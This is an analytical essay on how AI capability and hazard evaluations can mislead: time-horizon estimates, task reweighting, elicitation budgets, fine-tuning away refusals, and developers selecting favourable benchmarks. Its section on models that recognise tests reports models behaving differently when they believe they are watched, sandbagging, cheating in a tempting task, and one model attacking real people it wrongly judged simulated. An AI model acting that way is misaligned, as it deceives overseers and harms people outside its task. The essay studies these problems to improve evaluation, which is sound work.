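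Even software tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty for a model. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These differences are too consistent to be luck, so a suite with more of the tasks it always completed would give GPT-5 a longer horizon.

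Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define a model's time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks. They measure a task's length by the time a human takes to complete it, and the horizon is the length at which the model's average success rate over tasks of that length crosses one half. A different distribution can therefore give a different horizon for the same model.

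If evaluators knew which features of a task make it easy for a model, they could use those features to define groups for reweighting. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested several possible explanations for what makes tasks easy and found little or no support for any of them, though its author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

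In January 2026, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its suite and added 73, for a total of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Opus 4.5's time horizon rose by only 11%. METR attributes a small part of these changes to new testing software.

METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. The GPT-4 estimate is an exception, falling below the old interval's lower bound of 4.0 minutes. This exception is a little surprising because the intervals are meant to cover an entirely new set of tasks, and more than two thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

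Nguyen and Fithian's work suggests another reason why GPT-4's estimate moved so far. They refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, allowing a more flexible relationship between difficulty and human time, and found that difficulty hardly increased between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon is in that range, as both GPT-4 estimates are, has almost the same success rate on 4-minute and 15-minute tasks, so a small change in its results can move the 50% point a long way.

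The growth trend also changed, with the horizon for models released since 2023 doubling every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. The doubling time shortened because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would have left it unchanged. Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend less. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time moved by less than 10%, even though a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

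### Where the measurements stand in November 2026

By May 2026, models had become too capable for this suite, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evidence that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has added tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. A time horizon from the new suite isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's 12 hours, because the difference would reflect both progress and the change of tasks.

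The update also includes tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on some of these. Newsroom America describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. A model could therefore have a long horizon on one kind of research task and fail completely on another.

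*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam extrapolated the METR-style figures from another index of AI capability and the companies may not measure tasks as METR does. But even a tenth of either ratio would exceed the usual factor of two.

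If real attacks resemble messy office work, a score from tidy, checkable tasks overstates the danger. But parts of hacking are easy to check, since an exploit either works or doesn't, and a horizon measured on checkable tasks may be about right for those parts.

### Humanity's First Exam

Small changes to a question can also affect scores. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to give four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, their average score fell to 86%.

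Most of this drop is expected when a model must get 16 answers right instead of four. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, had a 93.8% chance of answering the same question correctly four times in a row. If failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its chance of getting all 16 answers right would be 0.938<sup>4</sup>, or 77.4%, compared with the measured 80.5%. The variants were also about as hard as the originals, with a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points among the top 12 models. Close variants therefore don't change the average score much in these families.

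One exception is a family of spatial questions in which 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, and they failed the other three questions 11 times in total.

Which figure matters depends on the use. A company automating a task needs the model to succeed every time, while an attacker who can easily retry and recognize a success needs it to succeed only once. The top five models got at least one of the 16 answers right in almost every family.

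The mix of question types has a larger effect. Kelly and colleagues break down the 16-answer score into four categories, so the half-to-double limits on group shares can be applied to it directly. The benchmark has 40 families on mathematics and algorithms, 18 on reasoning and language, 27 on spatial problems and 51 on vision. It tests ordinary abilities, but the table treats the highest score as the worst case, as for a hazard score:

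| Model | Published score | Best case | Worst case | AM | RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 91.0% | 94.9% | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 75.2% | 88.2% | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.7% | 40.1% | 62.4% | 0.26 | 0.57 |

The bracket for Fable 5.1 is almost six times as wide as the one for Astra. Astra scored between 89% and 98% in every category, while Fable 5.1 scored 82% on reasoning and language but only 31% on vision. AM reflects this difference, but RM barely does. The category scores are uncertain, especially for reasoning and language, where the 95% interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 65% to 96%.

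How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to these differences. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, one of the models' weakest areas. Across 19 subcategories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Kelly and colleagues compared slightly different sets of questions for humans and models, all written to make models fail, so the correlation may not hold for other tests. Still, it is a reason not to use human working time as the only measure of how different two tasks are.

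### Random weights and worst prompts

Older studies tried to measure the effect of the evaluation distribution without collecting new tasks. The 100,000 random weightings that Ailem and colleagues drew in 2024 moved scores by up to 10% on three benchmarks, about as much as chance alone would. A short calculation confirms this. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, and every possible set of weights is equally likely, the weighted score has a standard deviation of

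√(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1)).

For 1,200 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard deviation is 1.15 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 100,000 draws should fall about 4.4 standard deviations above and below the average, a range of about 10 points. At an accuracy of 50%, the range would be about 13 points. The reported 10% must therefore be the full width of the range, because a shift of 10 points in one direction would be at least seven standard deviations.

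The formula contains the accuracy and the number of questions but nothing about their content. This explains why Ailem and colleagues found similar ranges for all models on the same benchmark. (On the fourth benchmark, which tests summaries of news articles, scores moved by at most 3%. That test gives partial credit, so its scores vary less from item to item.)

Random weights also produce scores far from the worst case. With 1,200 questions and an accuracy of 60%, 100,000 random draws would give scores between about 54% and 66%. If each question's weight could halve or double, the worst-case score would be 30% and the best-case score 80%. Random draws almost never reach these extremes because the higher weights fall on both correct and incorrect answers, so their effects largely cancel out. Random draws don't represent a realistic shift either, since that would change the weights of related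 questions together.

The cluster-based weights in the same study changed some models' rankings by as many as five places. However, Ailem and colleagues formed the clusters from the models' results, so chance successes could have influenced the clusters.

*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) kept the tasks the same and changed only the wording. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each request and had another model compare the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, had a win rate of 32% with the original wording. Choosing the worst wording separately for each request gave 9%, and choosing the best gave 55%. The original score is almost exactly halfway between them (RM = 0.50). Part of the gap between worst and best is again luck. Hardly any wording was the worst for all seven models tested.

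## What if the result on each task is itself uncertain?

Breuer and Csiszár divide a financial model into two parts. The distribution of events gives the probability of each outcome, such as each possible share price next month. The pricing function gives the portfolio's value for each outcome. A bank can be wrong about either part, and Breuer and Csiszár call these two risks distribution model risk and pricing model risk. They measure only distribution model risk and refer readers to Cont for pricing model risk.

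In the hazard score, Σ *v<sub>i</sub>* *s<sub>i</sub>*, the weights correspond to the distribution and the success rates to the pricing function. A success rate depends partly on elicitation (the tools, prompts and computing budget), so someone else may get a different result from the same model on the same task. For example, a better prompt might turn half of the failures into successes. Reweighting can't represent that change because it takes the measured success rates as given.

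Some recorded failures come from mistakes in the test rather than from the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it once ran a cyber evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. Mistakes can also make a model look more capable, as the accidental head start on the Zero Energy network may have done.

### The same games in two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. It doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but it shows the effect of elicitation unusually clearly, because the ARC Prize foundation runs the same model on it in two set-ups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other set-up, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's reasoning between requests and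 condenses long conversations, so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) points out that it needed the adapter to do so. In the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

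Changing the weights within the half-to-double limits can't produce a difference this large. The model missed 29.7% of the available score in the standard set-up. If no weight can fall by more than half, the missed share can't fall below about 15%, so the score can't exceed about 85%.

ARC Prize's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra also show how settings interact:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
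|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points in the standard set-up but almost nothing with the adapter. An evaluator who measures the gain from one setting therefore can't assume the same gain after changing another. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run, so a large budget isn't proof of good elicitation. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gives only the 99.9% figure, though on a hazard test a developer might prefer to quote the lower one.

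### Fine-tuning and bigger budgets on dangerous tasks

OpenAI measured the effect of fine-tuning before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then trained it further on biology problems, giving it a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges.

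The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the human expert baseline of about 20%. Part of the overall improvement came from removing refusals and part from greater ability. The model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

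Fine-tuning had little effect on the hacking scores. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues say this is because the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and because browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. They also tried training on successful solutions, choosing the best of several attempts, and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none of these added more than four percentage points.

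A larger computing budget seems to matter more for hacking, at least with newer models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and the operator needed no particular skill to do this. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to performance, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off.

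AISI found that about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those needed up to 50 million. A test with a smaller budget would have recorded these tasks as failures. In a separate AISI study of seven benchmarks, more computing raised success rates by up to 25%, according to the news site The Decoder. The number of tokens a model needed grew with the time a human expert would take, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

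Testers can set such limits partly for their own convenience. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI kept a token limit on one benchmark; without it, models would have succeeded too often for AISI to estimate their time horizons reliably. This is a sensible way to track progress over time, but a score measured under that limit is a poor estimate of what an attacker without one could achieve.

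### Models that recognize a test

Even with identical tools and budgets, a model may behave differently in a test and in real use if it can tell the two apart. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing assumes behaviour in the test is a guide to behaviour afterwards. It compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which diesel cars detected official tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A model could also deliberately score below its ability on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging.

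Kovařík and colleagues illustrate the difference this makes with a calculation. A company gives even odds that its coding model is misaligned, and runs it on 1,000 tests. If a misaligned model would write insecure code 1% of the time in any setting, the chance that it passes every test is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that the model is aligned. But if a misaligned model can recognize tests and behaves well in all of them, the odds stay even however many tests the model passes.

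Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a trial before release, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of how it behaves rather than what it can do) in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this finding.

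A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's own measure counts a transcript only if the model's internal state connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts the share of such transcripts at 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, both of which an evaluator would need to adjust a score.

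Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to measure the effect by rewriting test prompts to look more like ordinary use. They started with 371 role-playing scenarios in which a model could be honest or deceptive. A language model wrote seven versions of each scenario that were meant to be more natural, and the researchers kept the one that a classifier trained on another model's internal activity rated least like a test. They gave both the original and the rewritten prompts to six models.

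On average, honest answers rose by 12.6 percentage points, deceptive answers fell by 25.5 points and refusals rose by 12.8 points. Deceptive answers fell most for Llama 3.3 70B, the model whose activity the classifier used (39 points), and least for the smaller gpt-oss model (3 points, which was not statistically significant).

It isn't clear how much of this change was due to models recognizing a test. Even after rewriting, the classifier rated only 26% of the prompts as resembling real use, up from 15%. Some rewrites also seem to have changed the request. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, the original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague. In the rewritten version, a user competing with that colleague asks for advice on spreading the rumours. A model might well act out the first and refuse the second for reasons unrelated to recognizing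 a test.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat, to which peralice added one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

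A model's belief about what a test measures may matter more than whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong objective shifted them in the other. The line that peralice added also named an objective, which may explain its effect.

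A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside one of AISI's cyber evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that attacks more readily because it thinks its targets aren't real could get a higher hazard score in a test than in use.

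All of these experiments studied how models choose to behave, and none measured the share of dangerous tasks that a model can complete. But they show that results can differ between testing and use in either direction, so an evaluator has no general reason to correct a hazard score only upwards for evaluation awareness. The case for an upward correction is much stronger for elicitation, because a skilled attacker can keep whichever set-up works best.

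### Combining both uncertainties

To include both kinds of uncertainty, the evaluator gives each group a range of success rates, from *l<sub>g</sub>* to *u<sub>g</sub>*, alongside the range of weights. A higher success rate in any group can only raise the score. The worst case therefore uses the upper rate in every group and the best case uses the lower rate:

worst case = max<sub>*v*</sub> Σ *v<sub>g</sub>* *u<sub>g</sub>*, best case = min<sub>*v*</sub> Σ *v<sub>g</sub>* *l<sub>g</sub>*.

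Each is the same linear programme as before with different rates.

If better elicitation could raise every success rate in the running example by half, the upper rates would be 7.5%, 30%, 45% and 90% for groups A to D. The order of the groups doesn't change, so the worst-case mix stays the same, and the worst case rises from 29% to 43.5%. The best case stays at 12.5%, because better elicitation may add nothing.

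| What may vary | Best case | Worst case | AM | RM | Verdict at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group weights, half to double | 12.5% | 29% | 0.45 | 0.55 | Below |
| Success rates, up to half higher | 20% | 30% | 0.50 | 1.00 | Undecided |
| Both | 12.5% | 43.5% | 1.18 | 0.76 | Undecided |

Each uncertainty alone puts the worst case 9 or 10 points above the reported score, but together they put it 23.5 points above, because better elicitation adds most in the groups that the worst-case mix weights more heavily. RM also rises. If only elicitation varies, the reported score is the best case by construction, so RM is 1.

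Combining two worst cases seems reasonable because an attacker with the skill to get the most out of a model is probably also good at finding the tasks it does best. If the two cases were unrelated, combining them could be too pessimistic, since both would occur only by bad luck.

Evaluation awareness would widen the range in both directions. If success rates in real use could also be a fifth lower than in the test, the best case would fall to 10%.

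A single factor for every group is a strong assumption. Better elicitation could raise the overall score from 20% to 30% in several ways, each with its own worst case:

| Change in success rates | New score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate rises by half | 30% | 43.5% |
| Every rate rises by 10 points | 30% | 39% |
| Only group A's rate rises, from 5% to 30% | 30% | 34.5% |

AISI found that longer tasks need more tokens, so if group A contains the longest tasks, the last row may be closest to the effect of a larger budget. Reporting only the new average would hide the difference between these cases.

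The evaluator also has to apply the factor to group success rates rather than single results. If the model attempts each task once, multiplying a failure by 1.5 still gives zero, and a success can't exceed 100%, so nothing changes. A factor also has no effect on a group in which the model never succeeded, so the evaluator should add percentage points there instead. The biology questions that gpt-oss refused to answer are an example.

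### Can evidence limit the factor?

A factor of 1.5 is within the range of measured gains. The adapter multiplied GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.59 and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 1.42. On AISI's attack scenarios, ten times the budget multiplied performance by up to 1.59, if the 59% is a relative gain. Performance there rose linearly with the logarithm of the budget, so about seven times the budget would have been enough for a factor of 1.5 in the most responsive case.

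Somebody has already achieved these gains, so they give a lower limit for the factor. An upper limit is harder to get. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why their own attempt may have fallen short, including small training sets, simple tools and no additional training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. A factor measured on last year's model could also be too low for this year's. In tests that AISI and Irregular ran with different budgets, AISI found that newer models kept improving at high budgets while older ones gained less.

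Testing a model on harder tasks is one way to look for an upper limit on its capabilities. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release, but could not set an upper limit. Setting one from tests alone would have required more hard tasks.

A limit for a particular kind of attacker is more realistic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on whether their elicitation matches what attackers could do. One developer's policy scores 75% on this criterion. It requires the developer to extrapolate from its own elicitation effort to the resources of attackers in each threat model, but it doesn't specify those resources. An evaluator who had a figure for them could use a curve like AISI's. For example, if the test used 10 million tokens per attempt and the attacker could use 100 million, the factor would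 be at most about 1.6 for models like those AISI tested.

Such a limit covers only the methods the evaluator tried, and it would need an expiry date because attackers may find better tools after the release. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Still, others can check a claim that a model is "below the threshold for an attacker with this budget and these tools".

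### A bracket too wide to decide anything

The combined bracket in the example runs from well below the threshold to well above it, so a regulator could reasonably complain that the method has replaced a clear answer with an inconclusive one. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses would need to score below about 14% to pass, since its worst case is 2.175 times its score.

But the range can also show which measurement to make next. If the evaluator learned the true task mix and it matched the benchmark's, the range would still be 20% to 30% and the verdict still "undecided". If a thorough attempt at elicitation produced no gain, the range would return to 12.5% to 29% and the model would pass. So elicitation is the better place to start.

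The calculation can also show which tasks to run again. Groups C and D account for 12 of the 14.5 points that elicitation adds to the worst case, and they contain only 30 tasks. If better elicitation made no difference on these 30, the worst case would fall from 43.5% to 31.5%, which is still slightly too high. If it made no difference in group B either, the worst case would be 29.5%. Group A's 40 tasks could wait, unless the groups are steps in one attack. In that case, group A is the bottleneck and should be rerun first.

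The evaluator shouldn't expect the new runs to clear the model easily, because the worst case would be so close to the 30% threshold that one extra success in group D would push it back above. If the runs instead confirmed that every rate is 1.5 times as high as first measured, the new measured score would be 30% and the bracket would be 18.75% to 43.5%. The remaining uncertainty would be about the task mix, so the evaluator would next need evidence about what attackers try to do.

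## Does the range survive when the developer chooses the test?

AM and RM locate a reported score within its bracket, but someone has to choose which score to report. Barrieu and Scandolo don't cover how to choose the reference model and refer readers to other work on it. In AI testing, the developer often makes this choice for its own model, and may also choose the tolerance set and its size. The developer has a reason to prefer a lenient test, because a score below the threshold spares it the cost of further safeguards.

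### The most favourable mix

Suppose the developer in the running example picks the best-case mix that the half-to-double limits on group shares allow. This mix puts 70% of the weight on group A, 15% on B, 10% on C and 5% on D, and the developer reports the resulting score of 12.5%. The evaluator can hardly object, because the mix satisfies the evaluator's own limits.

The developer then applies the same half-to-double rule around its own mix. This makes the tolerance set a centred set, which contains distributions close to the reference and moves when the reference moves. Group B can now have at most 30% of the weight, C at most 20% and D at most 10%. In the worst case, all three reach these limits and A gets the remaining 40%. This is the original benchmark's mix, so the worst case is the benchmark's ordinary score of 20%. The best case is 8.75%. The top of the range is ten points below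 the 30% threshold and nine points below the true worst case of 29%.

A fixed set stays the same whichever reference the developer uses. If the limits always apply to the original benchmark's shares, the bracket remains 12.5% to 29%. The reported score is at the lower end of that bracket, so RM is 1 and AM is 29/12.5 − 1 = 1.32.

The table compares three developers who test the same model with different mixes:

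| Developer's mix | Reported score | Centred bracket | Centred AM, RM | Fixed bracket | Fixed AM, RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 12.5% | 8.75–20% | 0.60, 0.67 | 12.5–29% | 1.32, 1.00 |
| Benchmark's own | 20% | 12.5–29% | 0.45, 0.55 | 12.5–29% | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Most severe | 29% | 20–38.5% | 0.33, 0.51 | 12.5–29% | 0, 0 |

With centred sets, the developer who chose the most favourable mix passes easily, while the one who chose the most severe mix gets "undecided", so the rule penalizes caution. The centred AM and RM rise a little as the mix becomes more favourable, but a reader normally sees only one row of this table. The reader cannot conclude anything from an RM of 0.67 alone, because reweighting single tasks gives the same value for any score up to a third.

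### Covering the true worst case takes a factor of four

The developer could offer to widen its centred set. To include every mix in the fixed set, it would have to allow each share to change by a factor of four, because ratios of weights multiply. If *w* is a group's benchmark share, *w*′ its share in the developer's mix and *v* its share in some alternative, then

*v*/*w*′ = (*v*/*w*) × (*w*/*w*′).

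Each ratio on the right can be as large as two. For groups C and D, both are. The true worst-case mix gives them 40% and 20% of the weight, compared with 10% and 5% in the developer's mix. (A factor of 3.9 is enough to reach a score of 29%, through a slightly different mix.)

This also undermines the break-even factor, the size of shift at which the worst case reaches the threshold. The factor is about 2.14 for the benchmark's own mix but about 4.17 for the developer's. The developer could truthfully announce that its model stays below the threshold even if every group's share can quadruple or fall to a quarter of its original size. That result would sound far more robust than an honest evaluator's result for the same model.

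The correction must be even larger for relative entropy. Within a radius of 0.105 around the benchmark, the most favourable mix of groups gives a score of 13%. A ball of the same radius around that mix gives a range of about 9% to 19%, so its worst case is below the benchmark's ordinary score. The distance from the favourable mix to the original worst-case mix is about 0.52, five times the radius. For very small balls the multiple is four, because doubling the shift in weights quadruples the relative entropy.

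Centred sets also allow the benchmark to drift. If each new version only has to stay within the half-to-double limits around the previous version, the developer can report 12.5% this year and 8.75% next year for a model whose abilities haven't changed.

There is still a case for centred sets when evidence determines the reference. A bank estimates its reference model from prices, so the centre of the set carries information. An evaluator who updates a benchmark because attackers have changed their methods may also want the alternatives to move with it, since a fixed set from two years ago could be out of date. But if the developer can choose the reference freely, the centre mainly reflects the developer's preference.

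### Why the local measure is always one half

LM, the limit of RM for very small tolerance sets, doesn't depend on the size of the set. But it can't detect a favourable choice of reference when the sets are relative-entropy balls, because it is then one half for every reference.

The extreme mixes in such a ball have weights proportional to *w<sub>i</sub>* e<sup>θ*s<sub>i</sub>*</sup>, where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the success rate on group or task *i*. Let *S* be the reported score, and let σ² = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *S*)² be the variance of the success rates under the reference mix. When θ is small, the new score and its relative entropy are approximately

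*S* + θσ² and *D* = θ²σ²/2.

Setting *D* equal to the radius *k* gives θ = ±√(2*k*)/σ. The worst case is then about *S* + σ√(2*k*), and the best case is about *S* − σ√(2*k*). The reported score is halfway between them, so

RM → σ√(2*k*) / 2σ√(2*k*) = ½.

The reference mix affects *S* and σ, but both cancel unless all success rates are equal under the reference, in which case the bracket is a single point and RM is undefined. Barrieu and Scandolo's result for VaR under the Kolmogorov and Lévy distances has a similar cause, a set they describe as "asymptotically symmetrical" around the reference. The half-to-double rule also gives one half if the factor of two shrinks towards one.

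Larger balls aren't much better. Carrying the approximation one step further gives

RM ≈ ½ + γ√(2*k*)/12,

where γ is the skewness of the success rates, a measure of how lopsided their distribution is. At a radius of 0.105, this gives about 0.55 for the benchmark's own mix and 0.56 for the most favourable mix in the ball around it. The true RM values agree with both figures to within 0.01. A reader could not distinguish the honest report from the selective one by looking at RM.

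One kind of small change does reveal the selection. Suppose each alternative moves a small share ε of the weight from the reference to some other mix of the groups. The score rises most if that share all goes to group D, where the model succeeds 60% of the time, and falls most if it all goes to group A, where the model succeeds 5% of the time. RM is then (60 − *S*)/55 for every ε, with *S* in percent. It is 0.73 for the benchmark's own mix, 0.86 for the most favourable mix and 0.56 for the most severe. RM reveals the selection here because the two extremes don't depend on the reference, so the reported score is in effect compared with the fixed set of all possible mixes.

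### Choosing the groups

A fixed set offers little protection if the developer defines it. Suppose the developer keeps the benchmark's honest mix but merges groups A and D into one category and groups B and C into another. The model completes 8 of the 50 tasks in the first category and 12 of the 50 in the second, so the success rates are 16% and 24%. Under the half-to-double rule, the bracket is only 18% to 22%.

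The developer has hidden the model's strength on group D by averaging it with the group where the model is weakest. If the categories have sensible names, such as "attacks on servers" and "attacks on applications", a reader may not notice. A developer that defines the categories after seeing the results can search for the merger that gives the narrowest bracket.

Shrinking the set is simpler but easier to spot. With the original four groups and a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, the worst case falls from 29% to 25%.

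### Reporting the lowest of several benchmarks

A developer can also choose which benchmark to report without changing any of them. Suppose a model's scores on five equally valid benchmarks are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, or about 14%, and a developer could report only that score.

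| Benchmarks run | Average lowest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 17.2% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 12.3% |
| 20 | 10.7% |

If the benchmarks share many tasks, their scores vary together and the effect is smaller. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of the five is about 16% on average.

Letting the developer choose the benchmark can have a large effect on decisions near the threshold. A model with an average score of 32% should fail a 30% threshold, but it passes 34% of the time on one benchmark chosen at random and 88% of the time if the developer can report the lowest of five scores.

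A reader who knows that the developer ran five benchmarks can add the expected 5.8 points back to the score. If the reader only assumes five and the developer ran twenty, the corrected score is still 3.5 points too low on average. If the developer ran only one, the correction unfairly raises its score by 5.8 points.

### Selection can leave the reader better informed

Economists have studied this problem in other settings. Kovařík and colleagues recommend applying this research on monitoring and testing to AI evaluations, particularly to check arguments that a model is safe because it passed a test.

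*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) examines whether an evaluator learns more from random results or from the same number of results that an interested party has picked from a larger batch. If the evaluator knows the batch size and expects the selection, the answer depends on the shape of the distribution of random variation. If that distribution is normal, the selected results are always more informative.

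In the example with five benchmarks, the lowest score has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, compared with 5 for a benchmark chosen at random. A reader who adds back 5.8 points therefore gets a better estimate from the benchmark the developer chose than from a random one. Some examiners rely on this principle. According to Di Tillio and colleagues, candidates for the *agrégation*, a French examination for teaching posts, draw two subjects and present the one they prefer.

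Selection does harm if extreme results in the selected direction are too common. Di Tillio and colleagues show this for exponential variation, which for hazard scores would mean a long tail of unusually low results. If the five benchmarks had such a tail and the same standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest score would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Such a tail could well occur in AI testing, because a configuration mistake can make a task impossible, as AISI once discovered, and a developer looking for the lowest score would tend to pick the broken test.

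The way a developer selects the test also matters. Suppose a developer keeps trying benchmarks until one gives a score below 30%, then publishes that score. The published score averages 19.7% for a model with a true average of 20%, and 26.7% for a model with a true average of 32%. The 12-point difference between the models shrinks to 7, whereas reporting the lowest of five scores would preserve all of it. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that cutting off results at a limit like this harms the evaluator even when the variation is normally distributed. Every model also passes eventually, so a pass gives the evaluator no information about the model.

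All of this assumes that the evaluator knows how much scores vary between benchmarks, but for new dangerous capabilities there may be only one or two benchmarks to compare. The evaluator also needs to know how many benchmarks the developer tried. In the 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the evaluator, although selected results can still be better than random ones. They also find that unanticipated selection can help an evaluator who starts out strongly favouring rejection, because it may prevent more wrong rejections than it causes wrong acceptances. This might apply to a regulator who presumes every new model dangerous, but would not apply to one who presumes models safe.

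### When silence gives the developer away

A reader can also treat missing results as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples who can't lie about the number of apples but can be vague. If the label promises at least six, a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best to state the exact number.

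The same reasoning could lead a developer to publish its results for each group of tasks. Suppose it publishes only the score of 12.5% and the mix of tasks behind it. A reader who applies the fixed set knows that some groups could have four times as much weight in the worst case. If all the model's successes were in those groups, the worst case would be 50%, so a sceptical regulator would require further safeguards. Publishing the group rates would reduce the worst case to 29% and let the model pass, even though those rates would also expose the developer's favourable choice of mix.

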